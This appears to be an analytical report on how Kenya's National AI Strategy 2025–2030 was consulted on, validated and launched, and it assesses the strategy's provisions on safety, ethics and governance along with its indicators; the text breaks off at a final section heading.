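# Kenya's National AI Strategy 2025–2030: consultation, validation and launch

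## Who was consulted in 2024, and what they asked for

The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), by Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, is the country's first national AI strategy. It is a policy document, not a law, and sets out the government's aims to 2030 for computing infrastructure, data, research, skills, investment, regulation and ethics. Work on it began in April 2024, and the ministry launched the final text in Nairobi on 27 March 2025. During 2024 the ministry and its consultants held workshops, interviews, focus groups and town hall meetings, and ran an online survey. Kenya's constitution recognises public participation as a democratic right, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How people could shape the future of AI in Kenya* (2024), so it matters who took part.

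Kenya had no law specific to AI when work on the strategy began, and it still had none when the strategy was published. However, the Data Protection Act of 2019 regulates automated decisions about people, and the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 may apply to malicious uses of AI. The government first took up AI in 2018, when it set up a taskforce on AI and distributed ledgers (the technology behind blockchains). According to CADE's *Kenya launches project to develop National AI Strategy*, the taskforce's 2019 report recommended investment in infrastructure and skills, and regulation that would balance protecting citizens with allowing private innovation. The National Digital Master Plan 2022–2032 then called for a national AI strategy that would cover safety, ethics, access to datasets, and standards and evaluation tools, among other things.

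The Robotics Society of Kenya, which is outside government, drafted a bill in 2023 to create a regulatory body and make robotics and AI businesses register for a licence. Technology experts complained that the bill was flawed and that its drafters had not involved stakeholders, according to TechMoran's *Kenya Kicks-off Development of National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The ministry later wrote that the bill lacked meaningful support from government, regulators, civil society or companies. That experience may help explain why the ministry emphasised consultation a year later, though the ministry does not make this link. Separately, the Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for organisations that develop, provide or use AI on 8 April 2024, the day the strategy work began.

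### Who paid, who advised and who did the work

The European Union and Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Cooperation and Development (BMZ) paid for the strategy. The Deutsche Gesellschaft für Internationale Zusammenarbeit (GIZ), Germany's development agency, administered their support. GIZ's FAIR Forward – Artificial Intelligence for All programme gave technical advice throughout, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*. The Kenyan ministry also thanks Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, without specifying what they contributed.

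The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network of more than 700 partners in over 50 countries, carried out the project. The Kenya Private Sector Alliance (KEPSA) described it in August 2024 as the body "tasked to develop" the strategy, and the ministry credits it with implementing the project. The network describes its own role more narrowly. It says in *AI in development* that it led the stakeholder engagement, and in its notice of the launch only that it supported that process. The ministry accepts sole responsibility for the strategy's contents in a closing note.

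Timothy Waema, a professor at the University of Nairobi, was the lead consultant and one of seven technical experts named by the ministry. Three of the others worked for the Global Partnership. The remaining three were Brian Omwenga of the Tech Innovators Network, Leonida Mutuku of the Local Development Research Institute and Melissa Omino, who directs the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Kenyan academics and researchers therefore helped prepare the strategy as well as giving their views on it.

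### From the kick-off to the working group

About 70 people from industry, academia, government and civil society met at the Mercure Hotel in Nairobi on 8 April 2024. The organisers wanted to identify gaps and opportunities in Kenya's AI sector, discuss existing initiatives and partnerships, define priorities for the strategy, and collect feedback on how the ministry should develop it. Participants then split into four groups, according to TechMoran, although it also quoted Waema promising to compile the results of six. They discussed regulation, data, talent, research and computing resources, and began to identify influential people and organisations that the ministry should involve.

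Participants discussed governance from the first day. In *Kenya's Path to AI*, Linda Gichohi described groups on legal and data governance, and discussion of the need for strong privacy policies and ways to protect individual rights. Gichohi was a legal fellow at the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a civil society forum on technology policy. Much of her article reads as a statement of what the strategy should contain, including clear explanations of algorithmic decisions, recourse for people harmed by AI systems, audits and penalties, so it is a poor guide to what participants agreed.

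Waema promised a similar session within two weeks. The ministry reports three large in-person workshops in all, the first presumably being the kick-off. Participants worked on a roadmap, a vision, guiding principles and a list of topics. They also voted for a smaller working group of thematic experts, whom the ministry describes as representatives of the broader AI community. The group met four times in person and twice online. Members heard presentations and responded with written comments and recommendations. They also checked the findings from the interviews and other research, and helped choose the strategy's priorities and implementation framework.

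In an annex, the ministry lists the group's 24 members:

- Ten came from business. The telecommunications company Safaricom had two seats. Microsoft, Royal Media Services, the Kenya Bankers Association, three smaller technology firms and two law firms had one each.
- Five came from research, policy and community organisations: AI Kenya, CIPIT, Research ICT Africa, iDinsights and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change.
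- Four worked for GIZ.
- Five came from government: three officials of the ministry itself, one from the Ministry of Defence and one from the Kenya Bureau of Standards.

GIZ had more seats than any other organisation, including the ministry responsible for the strategy. Together, GIZ and the ministry, which were running or advising the project, held seven of the 24 seats. The ministry does not make clear whether their staff won these seats in the peer vote or joined some other way.

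A steering committee of eight, seven from the ministry and one from GIZ, oversaw the work. Four of them, including the GIZ representative, Mark Gachara Irura, also sat in the working group. Civil society, academia and business could advise on the text but had no seat on the committee, which is not very surprising because a ministry normally controls its own policy documents.

Civil society also had little representation in the working group. AI Kenya is a community of practitioners, and the other four organisations in its category do research or policy work. No human rights organisation, trade union, consumer group or disability organisation had a seat, and neither did KICTANet. In Amnesty Kenya's *Design AI for Persons Living with Disabilities* (2024), a column written in a personal capacity, Amnesty International Kenya's executive director, Irũngũ Houghton, argued that disability inclusion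 had so far had little influence on national AI policy. He saw that week's strategy workshop as a chance to change this. The ministry did bring in United Disabled Persons of Kenya, but to convene town halls.

### What each group asked for

The consultants interviewed government representatives and development partners, and held focus groups with people from industry, academia and civil society. They also consulted AI experts, but the ministry reports no separate findings from those conversations.

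The interviewees made the most specific requests on safety. Several wanted platforms for testing AI systems, including sandboxes, which are controlled settings where developers can try a product before release. They wanted the strategy to define AI safety for the Global South, establish principles for safe and ethical use, and make clear who is responsible when an AI system makes a decision. They worried about privacy, misinformation, bias and public mistrust. They also complained that large technology companies had too much influence compared with small Kenyan firms, and that many Kenyans working in AI were stuck in entry-level jobs such as labelling data. These complaints give some idea of what a Global South definition of safety might include, but the ministry's summary has no proposed wording.

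Focus group participants talked more about control over data. They objected to Kenya's reliance on foreign data centres and asked for local processing capacity. They also wanted AI systems to draw on local languages, indigenous knowledge and data that represent Africans. They warned that too much regulation could stifle innovation, particularly in small and medium-sized firms. The ministry merges the sessions into a single summary, so readers can't tell which participants gave this warning. It would mean something different coming from start-up founders than from civil society groups.

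Town hall participants raised the widest range of harms. At every meeting, people mentioned threats to well-being, including misinformation, loss of privacy, and damage to critical thinking and creativity. They also feared for their jobs and asked the government to consider a welfare system for workers displaced by automation. They called for a unified legal framework and ethical guidelines, both flexible enough to keep up with the technology. They also wanted public awareness campaigns and designs that people with disabilities can use.

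The ministry describes citizens as taking part in the town halls, but elsewhere in the same document it describes these meetings as sessions with technology and innovation communities in county hubs. The record of one meeting fits the second description better. AI Kenya and the ministry held a town hall in Nairobi on 23 August 2024, from 8 to 11 a.m. The event brief in KICTANet's *Artificial Intelligence(AI) Townhall Meeting* (2024) is addressed to developers, AI enthusiasts, IT consultants, cloud providers and telecommunications companies. The organisers asked KICTANet to nominate people, and KICTANet (2024) posted an invitation online that required applicants to get confirmation before attending.

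Nine organisations convened the town halls, including AI Kenya, United Disabled Persons of Kenya, EldoHub, Lake Hub, Dedan Kimathi University of Technology, the Data Privacy and Governance Society and KEPSA. EldoHub held a meeting in Eldoret. KEPSA gave business an additional route into the process. Its technology board met on 16 August 2024 to comment on the strategy and agreed to send the ministry a joint private-sector position. KEPSA said the ministry meant the county meetings to reach women, young people, people with disabilities and other marginalised groups. In October 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that county governments were best placed to include such groups, but none of the nine convenors was a county government.

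The online survey was the only consultation method open to anyone with an internet connection. That requirement was a serious restriction, since the ministry put Kenya's internet penetration at 40.8% in early 2024. Responses came from 17 of the country's 47 counties, mostly from people in academia, civil society and for-profit companies. Respondents ranked research and development as their top priority, followed by education and workforce training, then ethical guidelines and regulation.

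Respondents disagreed about when to regulate. Some wanted to let AI show its potential first, with public participation shaping policy, while others wanted clear policies and laws from the outset. They agreed more about oversight. Most wanted transparency in how AI systems reach decisions and argued that algorithms should be open to public scrutiny. The ministry also reports strong demand for independent bodies to oversee the use of AI, evaluate projects and regularly assess their effects. This goes well beyond the sandboxes and principles that interviewees asked for, since an independent overseer could find fault with the government's own systems.

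The number of people behind each request is unknown. The ministry gives no count of interviews, focus groups, town halls or survey responses in the final strategy or in the version it published for comment in January 2025, the *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025* (2025). An official summary in the OECD's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), which Kenya's national contact point submitted more than a year after the launch, lists the same methods, also without numbers. "A majority of respondents" could therefore mean twenty people or two thousand. The findings are reasonable evidence of which concerns came up, but weak evidence of how common they were among Kenyans. The concerns were mostly about present-day harms, and none of the four summaries mentions loss of human control over advanced AI.

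### The stakeholder map

The ministry also published its reasoning about whom to involve. It started from a framework by CIPIT researchers, which CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* traces to their paper *Framing AI through an African Lens*. The framework is based on normative stakeholder theory, which concerns the moral claims different groups can make, including groups that own no part of the technology. In this framework, the claims are to fair economic opportunity, political equality and authenticity.

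The ministry then sorted eight groups by interest and influence. Interest is a group's right to expect the strategy to address its needs and wants, and influence is its ability to reward or sanction the strategy.

| Group | Some of its members | Interest | Influence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Start-up and telecoms associations, consultancies | High | High | Must be involved |
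| Researchers | Universities, AI Kenya, Microsoft's Africa research institute | High | High | Must be involved |
| Investors | GIZ, the EU, other donors, venture capital | High | High | Must be involved |
| Customers | Citizens, ministries, KEPSA | High | Low | Involved periodically |
| Infrastructure providers | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the ministry itself | High | Low | Involved periodically |
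| Communities | KICTANet, Law Society of Kenya, National Assembly | Low | High | Keep informed |
| Regulatory agencies | Data protection commissioner, Central Bank, Bureau of Standards | Low | High | Keep informed |
| Media and advertising | Media Council, Editors Guild | Low | Low | Inform periodically |

Some of these ratings are hard to defend. Citizens appear as purchasers of AI, although many will encounter it when a system makes decisions about them. KICTANet, a civil society forum on technology policy, and the data protection commissioner get the same low score for interest, which on the ministry's own definition means they have little right to expect the strategy to address their needs. The ministry also rates itself as having little influence over its own strategy.

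The final text also contains plain errors. The printed diagram has "Tech infrastructure providers, Customers" in two of its four quadrants and omits communities and regulators, even though the ministry refers readers to the diagram for those groups in the sentence below it. The table is probably more reliable, since the January draft has the same ratings. The draft also lists bodies called "COP AI" and "COP DPI" (digital public infrastructure). The final text expands "COP" to "Conference of the Parties", a term for treaty meetings, but it almost certainly stood for "community of practice", which the ministry uses elsewhere for a group of Kenyan AI practitioners.

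The ministry did not strictly follow the map when assigning seats in the working group. The Bureau of Standards, the Kenya Bankers Association and Royal Media Services had members in the group, although the map puts regulators, customers and media outside the circle that "must be involved". The map was accurate for citizens, who were consulted through the town halls, the survey and, later, the public comment period.

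## The validation workshops, the public comment period and the launch

Two groups of stakeholders heard a presentation of the strategy and mostly agreed with it before the public could read a draft. The ministry then gave the public six days in January 2025 to send written comments, and launched the final text just over two months later.

### The two validation workshops

A validation workshop is a meeting where stakeholders confirm or correct a nearly finished policy. Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy reports two, the first with public-sector stakeholders and the second with members of "the Kenyan AI ecosystem". Both groups had to validate the strategy's vision, guiding principles, key themes and pillars, and the method used to develop it. The ministry summarizes the result in one sentence, saying participants were "largely in agreement with the strategy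 as presented".

The ministry gives no dates, venues or attendance figures for the workshops. It doesn't explain how it chose the participants, what they objected to or whether it changed anything in response. Its summary for the OECD mentions the workshops but adds none of these details, and BMZ Digital.Global's account of the process doesn't mention the workshops. No minutes, list of participants or dissenting statement seems to be public. The word "largely" implies some disagreement, which could have concerned anything from minor wording to the whole approach to regulation.

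The ministry's list of what it wanted participants to validate included the strategy's vision, pillars and methodology. The vision is for Kenya to become Africa's leading hub for AI model innovation, and the pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Few people working in government or technology would oppose these. The list doesn't mention the strategy's more concrete contents, which in the January draft were 27 objectives and 86 flagship projects (the strategy's name for specific actions). The reported agreement is therefore some evidence that officials and AI professionals accepted the general direction, but weak evidence that they supported particular measures. Participants would also have had trouble judging the methodology without the numbers of interviews and survey responses, which are missing from the published text.

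The workshops came before the public comment period, because the January draft already contains the paragraph about them, including the words "largely in agreement". The final strategy repeats that paragraph almost unchanged. The ministry says the workshops followed data collection and drafting, so they probably took place between late August 2024, when the Nairobi town hall was held, and mid-January 2025. Participants could not have considered the public's written comments, and their agreement does not cover any later changes to the text.

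The Kenya Bureau of Standards reversed this order for its AI code of practice. Musumba's *Validation of DKS 3007 Code of Practice for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the bureau collected public comments first and then held a validation workshop in Nairobi from 10 to 13 January 2025, mainly to address them. That workshop is easy to confuse with the strategy's because it took place days before the draft strategy appeared. Musumba's *Kenya AI Statement of Principles Workshop* reports that a workshop for a third process, on a national statement of AI principles, took place later that month at a two-day event that drew more than 120 people.

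### Six days for written comments

The January draft was on the ministry's website by 3.34 p.m. on Tuesday 14 January 2025, when a member of KICTANet's mailing list shared the link. That message is included in Ngumi's (2025) reply, *Invitation to Review the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030*. A government notices website posted the ministry's call for comments (2025) the next day, with a deadline of Sunday 19 January.

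How long people had depends on when they heard about it. These figures include both the starting day and the deadline:

| Starting point | Calendar days | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Draft online, Tuesday 14 January | 6 | 4 |
| Notice on the government website, Wednesday 15 January | 5 | 3 |
| KICTANet's call to its members, Friday 17 January | 3 | 1 |

In its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, the ministry invited submissions from the public, stakeholders and anyone else interested. People could write to the steering committee by email or at a postal address in Nairobi, with a deadline that fell on a Sunday.

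Commenters had to use a template. For each point, they gave the section of the strategy, quoted the provision, wrote the exact wording they wanted instead, and explained why. This lets officials compare competing amendments line by line. It suits lawyers and organisations with policy staff much better than it suits someone who is worried about losing a job to automation but has no specific wording to propose. It is also awkward for commenters who think the strategy has the wrong priorities or leaves something out. The ministry evidently found the format useful, because it used nearly the same one in its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026).

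KICTANet tried to make commenting easier. On the morning of Friday 17 January, its communications officer, David Indeje, asked members to spend a few minutes on the draft and send in their views. KICTANet's *Contribute to the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025* offered them the ministry's template or an online form. KICTANet promised to compile the responses and forward them to the ministry. It concentrated on chapter 4, on the strategy's foundations, and chapter 5, on its goals, objectives and flagship projects. That was sensible with one working day left, but it meant KICTANet did not direct members to chapter 3, where the ministry summarised what people had asked for in 2024 and rated KICTANet as having little interest in the strategy.

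One member suggested narrowing the task further by having commenters choose one of the seven themes in chapter 5, pick an objective or flagship project within it, and propose alternative text with a justification. The member pasted the whole list of goals, projects and performance indicators into the email. The list covered only one part of a draft of about 70 pages, but it ranged from semiconductor manufacturing and pension fund investment to school curricula and complaints procedures. It is not clear how many members responded, and KICTANet does not seem to have published a compiled submission.

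### What Kenyan law requires

The ministry accepted in its notice that the constitution requires public participation in policymaking, and so treated the strategy as covered even though it isn't a law. But Kenya had no national statute setting out how participation should work. Four bills on the subject had lapsed in Parliament since 2016, according to the Senate's *Report on Consideration of the Kenya Policy on Public Participation* (2025). The requirements came from the constitution and the courts. Article 10 makes public participation a national value that binds officials when they make or implement policy, and Article 232 requires public involvement in policymaking.

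The Supreme Court set out its guiding principles on public participation in 2019, in a case that British American Tobacco brought against new tobacco regulations. The court held that participation must be real and not a formality, and that the public must have reasonable notice and a reasonable opportunity to take part (Kenya Law, 2019). It set no minimum number of days, because what is reasonable depends on the case. The judges also drew on an earlier Court of Appeal ruling about public procurement. Under that ruling, the public should get a realistic time frame, and what is reasonable depends partly on how important the decision is and how strongly it affects people. If the matter is urgent, the government should explain why.

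Six days looks short by this standard for a five-year national strategy. The ministry's notice gave no reason for urgency. The ministry also published the draft online, although fewer than half of Kenyans used the internet. In a 2014 ruling on a county finance act, which the Supreme Court later quoted, High Court judge George Odunga held that officials could not just "tweet" a message and leave people to find it. He wanted them to use churches, mosques, public meetings and local-language radio stations. But the case concerned taxes, which he thought made the duty to consult heavier. The strategy imposes no taxes or penalties, so a court might expect less of the ministry.

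The ministry could also cite the Supreme Court's acceptance that written submissions can be a valid form of participation, and that one person's failure to get a hearing is not enough to annul a process. In the tobacco case, the lower courts had found that stakeholder meetings, discussions and communications were adequate, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place. The ministry could point to its own workshops, town halls and survey in 2024. But people at the town halls had no finished draft to respond to. They could raise concerns about AI, but most of the public could object to specific provisions only during the six days in January.

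It is hard to predict how a court would weigh all this. In late 2024 the Supreme Court refused to strike down a housing levy. According to Waiganjo (2024), in *Court's take on housing tax has impact on public participation*, most commentators thought it had retreated from the High Court's earlier guidelines on participation. In June 2026 the High Court upheld the impeachment of former deputy president Rigathi Gachagua, although more than 40 petitioners had argued that public participation was deficient. The Standard's *Courts put legal threshold of public participation in judgements on trial* noted that the same judges had a reputation for striking down more elaborate processes.

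Parliament has since moved towards firmer rules. In August 2026, Kihaki reported in *What the passage of Public Participation Bill means to Kenyans* that the National Assembly had approved the Public Participation Bill, 2025. In *The Public Participation Bill 2025*, the law firm Oraro had suggested adding a minimum notice period, for instance 30 days for significant matters, which is five times the ministry's comment period.

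The legal standard covers how officials treat comments as well as how much time they allow for them. In a 2015 case about coal mining in the Mui Basin, the High Court held that officials must consider in good faith all the views they receive, although they don't have to adopt them. Kenya's Senate committee on justice went further and concluded that policymakers should show that they took the feedback into account.

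The ministry does not appear to have published the public's written comments, a count of them or any replies. The final strategy's methodology section describes the ministry's interviews, workshops and survey but doesn't mention the comments. CIPIT, whose director helped prepare the strategy, lists a call for comments among the stages of the process, but refers readers to that same section for details. The ministry may well have used the submissions, and the text did change between January and March, but outsiders can't tell which changes, if any, came from the public.

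### From Barcelona to the launch in Nairobi

On 3 March 2025, six weeks after the comment deadline, John Tanui, the ministry's principal secretary (its most senior civil servant), announced that the draft was ready for release. He was in Barcelona for the Mobile World Congress, a telecommunications trade fair. Tanui said that the draft had been through due process, including public participation, according to Vidija (2025), in *Government to unveil AI draft policy in two months, says PS Tanui*. He also said that the lack of clear guidelines had made it harder to govern AI, and that the strategy would be a basis for developing policy frameworks. The launch came a little over three weeks later, sooner than the two months given in the headline.

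The launch took place on 27 March at the Kenyatta International Convention Centre in Nairobi. According to BMZ Digital.Global, more than 500 people from government, industry and academia attended. The kick-off meeting a year earlier had about 70 participants.

William Kabogo, the Cabinet Secretary (minister) for information, communications and the digital economy, was the chief guest and had signed the strategy's foreword. Tanui's acknowledgements in the strategy thank the Cabinet Secretary for "her" support, presumably meaning Kabogo's predecessor. In *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*, the ministry quotes Kabogo as promising that Kenya would not be "a spectator" but would shape its own digital future. He said that Kenya would create AI as well as consume it, and that government, business, academia and civil society all had to help achieve the vision. The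 ministry's account of the speech includes no budget, deadline or first project.

Kabogo also called the second pillar "Data and AI Governance", but in the strategy the second pillar is data alone and governance is one of four supporting "enablers". This may have been a slip or a simplification for the audience. Tanui was more specific about implementation. He mentioned innovation hubs already running and a new centre for digital and AI skills, set up with the United Nations Development Programme. The centre would also support innovation in the public sector.

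Germany's deputy ambassador, Alexander Fierley, called the strategy's participatory approach a global example and pledged continued support. The EU ambassador, Henriette Geiger, offered investment in secure digital infrastructure, help with research partnerships and support for AI governance frameworks. BMZ Digital.Global does not quote either ambassador on the amount of funding. It also quotes Melissa Omino of CIPIT, who said the participatory process had grounded the strategy in a holistic Kenyan perspective. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, in *Kenya National AI Strategy*, recommended the strategy as a valuable example for other countries. All of them had funded the strategy or helped produce it, so their praise is not independent evidence that the process was good.

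## What the strategy says on safety, ethics and governance

The final strategy has three pillars and four enablers: governance, talent development, investment, and ethics, equity and inclusion. Each pillar and enabler has a goal, with objectives and flagship projects under it. Most of the plans on safety, ethics and governance are under Goal 5 (governance) and Goal 7 (ethics, equity and inclusion), which together contain 24 of the 87 flagship projects. Safety is one of four objectives under governance, not a separate pillar or enabler, although some cybersecurity projects come under digital infrastructure.

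### Governance: guidance first, a law later

The ministry plans to start with two policies, one on AI and other emerging technologies and one on cybersecurity. It published a draft of the AI policy for comment in 2026. It also plans a "soft regulatory framework", a term it doesn't define. Soft regulation usually means guidelines, codes of practice and voluntary standards, which carry no legal penalties. An Act of Parliament on AI and other emerging technologies would follow "as AI matures in Kenya".

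The ministry gives no test for when AI has matured, so the government could put off the Act indefinitely. Respondents to the 2024 survey disagreed about whether to regulate early or wait, and this plan is closer to waiting. There are reasonable arguments for waiting, since guidance is easier to revise than an Act and costs small firms less to follow. But the ministry also writes in the strategy that existing laws are insufficient for AI and that the resulting uncertainty deters investment. Delaying the Act would prolong that uncertainty.

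In the meantime, the ministry wants to review existing laws, including those on employment, intellectual property and computer misuse. It also wants to align data, tax and cybersecurity laws across East Africa so that companies can transfer data between countries securely and legally. Its regulatory sandboxes are meant to inform regulation and standards, whereas interviewees in 2024 wanted them mainly for developers' own testing. A single sandbox could be designed to serve both purposes.

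Under its investment goal, the ministry also plans to revise AI policy and regulation to create a "favourable investment environment". A rule that protects the public may make Kenya less attractive to some investors, and the ministry doesn't say whether public protection or investment would take priority.

### Safety: standards, audits and a national institute

The safety objective has three projects. The first is to write local ethical and safety standards for developing and using AI. The second is to apply them through conformity assessment, safety audits, and technical specifications or regulations. Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or process meets a specified standard, for instance by testing or certification. A safety audit is usually broader and can cover how an organisation runs a system and responds to failures. The strategy doesn't specify who would carry out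 either check, or what would happen to a system that failed.

The third project is a national AI risk and safety institute. The ministry names the institute but doesn't specify its functions, powers, staff or reporting line. Similar institutes in other countries test AI models and research their risks. Kenya's could do the same, or it could write standards, audit government systems or advise ministers. These roles need different skills and budgets, and an auditor would need much more independence than an adviser.

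It is unclear whether Kenya had set up the institute by late 2026. In September of that year, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, as saying that discussions on AI safety had gained momentum after President William Ruto and President Emmanuel Macron of France held a session on the subject at the France-Africa Summit in Nairobi. His comments are evidence of diplomatic interest in a continental initiative, but they don't show that a national institute has opened.

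### Ethics: how the rules might work in practice

The strongest wording is under Goal 7, where the ministry plans a mandatory ethical impact assessment for public-sector AI. Assessors examine who a system could harm, how badly, and what its owner will do about it. The ministry also plans procurement guidelines, standards for particular sectors, and a way for citizens to complain.

Suppose a ministry wants to buy software that screens applications for cash benefits and recommends which ones to refuse. If the government carried out all these projects, the purchase might go roughly like this:

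1. The procurement guidelines would tell officials what to demand in the contract, such as access to test results and an explanation of how the software reaches its recommendations.
2. The impact assessment would look for people the software might wrongly reject. For example, it might treat a thin digital record as a sign of fraud, which would hurt older applicants in rural areas.
3. An assessor would check the software against Kenya's safety standards. If no standard covered this use, the ministry could try the software in a sandbox first, with staff still making every decision.
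4. After launch, a safety audit could compare refusals across regions and groups, and check whether staff ever overruled the software.
5. An applicant who thought the refusal was wrong could complain to the Commission on Administrative Justice, Kenya's ombudsman, which the strategy gives as an example of a body that could handle complaints.

The details in these steps are illustrative, because the ministry describes each instrument in a single line. Officials would not have to do the assessment until the government issued a binding rule requiring it. The existing Data Protection Act would apply in any case.

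The mandatory assessment covers only the public sector, so a private lender could use nearly the same software to reject loan applicants without doing one. The planned sector-specific standards might apply to the lender, but the ombudsman would probably not be much help, since it deals with complaints about public bodies.

The remaining projects under Goal 7 concern inclusion and public understanding. The ministry wants data labelling policies that address bias, a public collection of examples of ethical AI, and a framework for including women, people with disabilities and other underrepresented groups. It also plans a public awareness campaign and ethics training for government employees. In the benefits case, better data might prevent some wrongful refusals, and applicants who knew about AI would be more likely to realise they had grounds to complain.

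### What the ministry means by safety

The strategy's glossary defines edge computing and retrieval-augmented generation (a method of grounding a model's answers in a store of documents) but not AI safety. Judging by how the ministry uses the word, safety mostly concerns misuse, bias, breaches of privacy, cyberattacks and disinformation. The introduction lists automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance as threats. The indicator for Goal 7's first objective gives data breaches and privacy violations as examples of "unsafe or harmful AI behaviours".

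The security projects under Goal 1 include a task force on AI-specific threats within a proposed national cybersecurity centre, and threat detection systems in critical sectors. The ministry also wants to partner with global technology companies to combat misinformation and disinformation. This is practical because these companies run the platforms where false material spreads, but it would also make Kenya more dependent on companies that interviewees had described as too powerful.

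Neither the January draft nor the final text discusses AI systems escaping human control, or dangers specific to the most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. Both versions use the phrase "loss of control", but only about Kenyan data held by foreign companies. The nearest thing to a provision on the subject is a guiding principle of respect for "human autonomy and decision-making". The ministry also mentions the Bletchley Declaration, which Kenya and other governments signed at a British summit in 2023. That declaration raised the problem of keeping advanced AI in line with human intentions, but the ministry's summary covers only identifying AI risks and basing policy on them.

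This omission is understandable because consultees had mostly raised present-day harms, and the ministry wants Kenyan developers to concentrate on small models and models that run on local devices. Still, Kenyans use powerful models built abroad, and a dangerous model could affect them wherever its developer is based. The subject has since come up in Kenyan coverage of AI policy. Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* covers the planned policy together with a report intended to give policymakers a shared understanding of AI.

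In November 2024 Kenya also became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of governments that cooperate on testing AI. The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The National AI Strategy doesn't mention Kenya's membership, although it was launched four months after the network began. Its closest provisions are a programme of AI diplomacy and a general promise to cooperate with other countries on standards. The omission is odd because membership could give the proposed institute access to foreign expertise on testing.

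### Who has to do what, and by when

None of the 24 projects under Goals 5 and 7 has a named owner, deadline or budget. The strategy mentions an ombudsman only as an example of a possible complaints body. Owners and targets could come later, because the ministry says that implementation will happen in phases, with a national AI policy and a monitoring and evaluation framework among the milestones. It gives no dates for these milestones.

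The ministry set more specific targets elsewhere in the strategy. It wants three AI-capable data centres and a semiconductor factory within five years, an education programme for at least 1,000 potential investors, and a 100% pass rate for cybersecurity audits. Some of these targets look unrealistic, but outsiders will be able to tell whether Kenya has met them.

Goals 5 and 7 have indicators, but no baselines or numerical targets. The governance indicators count policies, standards, laws, partnerships and programmes. Counting standards shows whether officials have been active, but ten weak standards would score higher than two good ones. The public participation project is meant to involve the public, developers and consumers in making AI policy. Oddly, its intended outcome is greater public "support and buy-in", and its indicator is the number of government programmes that seek it. That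 number would not include a consultation that led the government to drop an unpopular AI project, even though that would be successful participation.

The main indicator for ethical and responsible AI is a reduction in reported incidents. This is a poor measure of safety because it depends on how many people report harm as well as how many suffer it. Suppose AI systems harm 100 people in one year and 10 report it. The next year the government opens a complaints service, 50 people are harmed, and 30 report it. Reported incidents have tripled even though harm has halved. The ministry lists a complaints service under the same objective, so if that project succeeds, it will probably make the indicator worse. Officials could also improve the figure by making complaints harder to file.

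The count would also tend to rise as more organisations adopted AI, even if each system became safer. Better measures would include serious incidents per system in use, the share of complaints that officials resolve, and the results of audits that don't depend on victims coming forward.

### What changed between January and March

The objectives of Goals 5 and 7 stayed the same between the ministry's January draft and the final text, and most of the projects changed little or not at all. The table shows the main differences.

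| Provision | January draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Applying safety standards (5.2.2) | Conformity assessment, technical specifications and regulations | Adds safety audits |
| Aligning regional laws (5.3.2) | East and Central Africa | East Africa only |
| Ethical framework (7.2.2) | Define ethical principles | Also define AI rights |
| Inclusion framework (7.2.5) | No such project | New project covering gender, disability and other underrepresented groups |
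| Inclusion indicators (7.2) | Representative datasets, ethical use cases | Adds the shares of women, and of people with disabilities and underrepresented groups, in AI |
| Awareness campaign (7.3.1) | AI rights, disinformation, misinformation, protection and safe development | Adds showcasing the benefits of AI |
| Public literacy indicator (7.3) | Number of campaigns and workshops | Percentage increase in public awareness |

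The inclusion framework is the only new project under either goal, and probably the most substantial change. The draft mentioned vulnerable groups in its plans for sector standards, but it had no project on gender or disability and no way to measure representation. The new indicators are useful because they track people's participation in AI, although the ministry gives no starting figures or targets.

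The draft strategy promised a public campaign about AI rights but included no project to define them. The final version fixed this gap by adding AI rights to the ethical framework, but it still doesn't list the rights. It would matter a lot to someone refused benefits whether those rights included an explanation, a human review or only a notice that the government had used AI.

The change to the literacy indicator is also an improvement, since holding more workshops doesn't guarantee that people learn anything. The addition to the awareness campaign, however, makes it partly promotional. A campaign can explain both benefits and risks, but people may trust it less if its sponsor also wants them to adopt the technology.

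Outside the two goals, the ministry also added a warning about cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance to the introduction, and a reference to "monitoring and oversight mechanisms" to the description of governance. It removed a passage that presented ethical AI rules and sandboxes as an opportunity for Kenya to set an example in the region, but it kept the sandbox project.

The timing of these changes doesn't show who caused them. The inclusion project, for example, could be a response to the January comments, but it also matches concerns that disability advocates and town hall participants raised in 2024, before the draft came out.

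### What happened to three requests from 2024

The ministry only partly met survey respondents' request for independent oversight. It planned audits, impact assessments and an institute, and added a phrase about oversight mechanisms, but it didn't promise that anyone doing this work would be independent of the government. The ombudsman is the clearest candidate for an independent check, but it would normally hear about a problem only after someone complained, and respondents wanted regular assessment.

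Interviewees had asked the ministry to define AI safety for the Global South. The strategy addresses this request by planning local safety standards, but it leaves the definition for later. Local standards could be valuable if they covered problems that foreign ones neglect, such as poor performance in Kenyan languages or the treatment of data labellers. They could also be foreign standards with a few changes of wording. The strategy doesn't indicate which is more likely.

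Town hall participants asked for a welfare system for displaced workers, but no flagship project provides for one. The ministry promises to address job displacement "proactively" and says retraining is necessary. The closest project is the review of employment law, which might lead to better protection against dismissal but wouldn't pay anyone an income. The talent projects mainly train people for work in AI, which is unlikely to help most of the farm, factory and service workers whose jobs the ministry considers at risk.

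The ministry may have considered a welfare scheme and rejected it. According to the January draft, its team generated 593 strategic options, graded them from A to D, and kept only those graded A, defined as "vital to survival as Kenya". The final text omits this account, and neither version lists the discarded options.

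## How participants and outside reviewers judged the consultation

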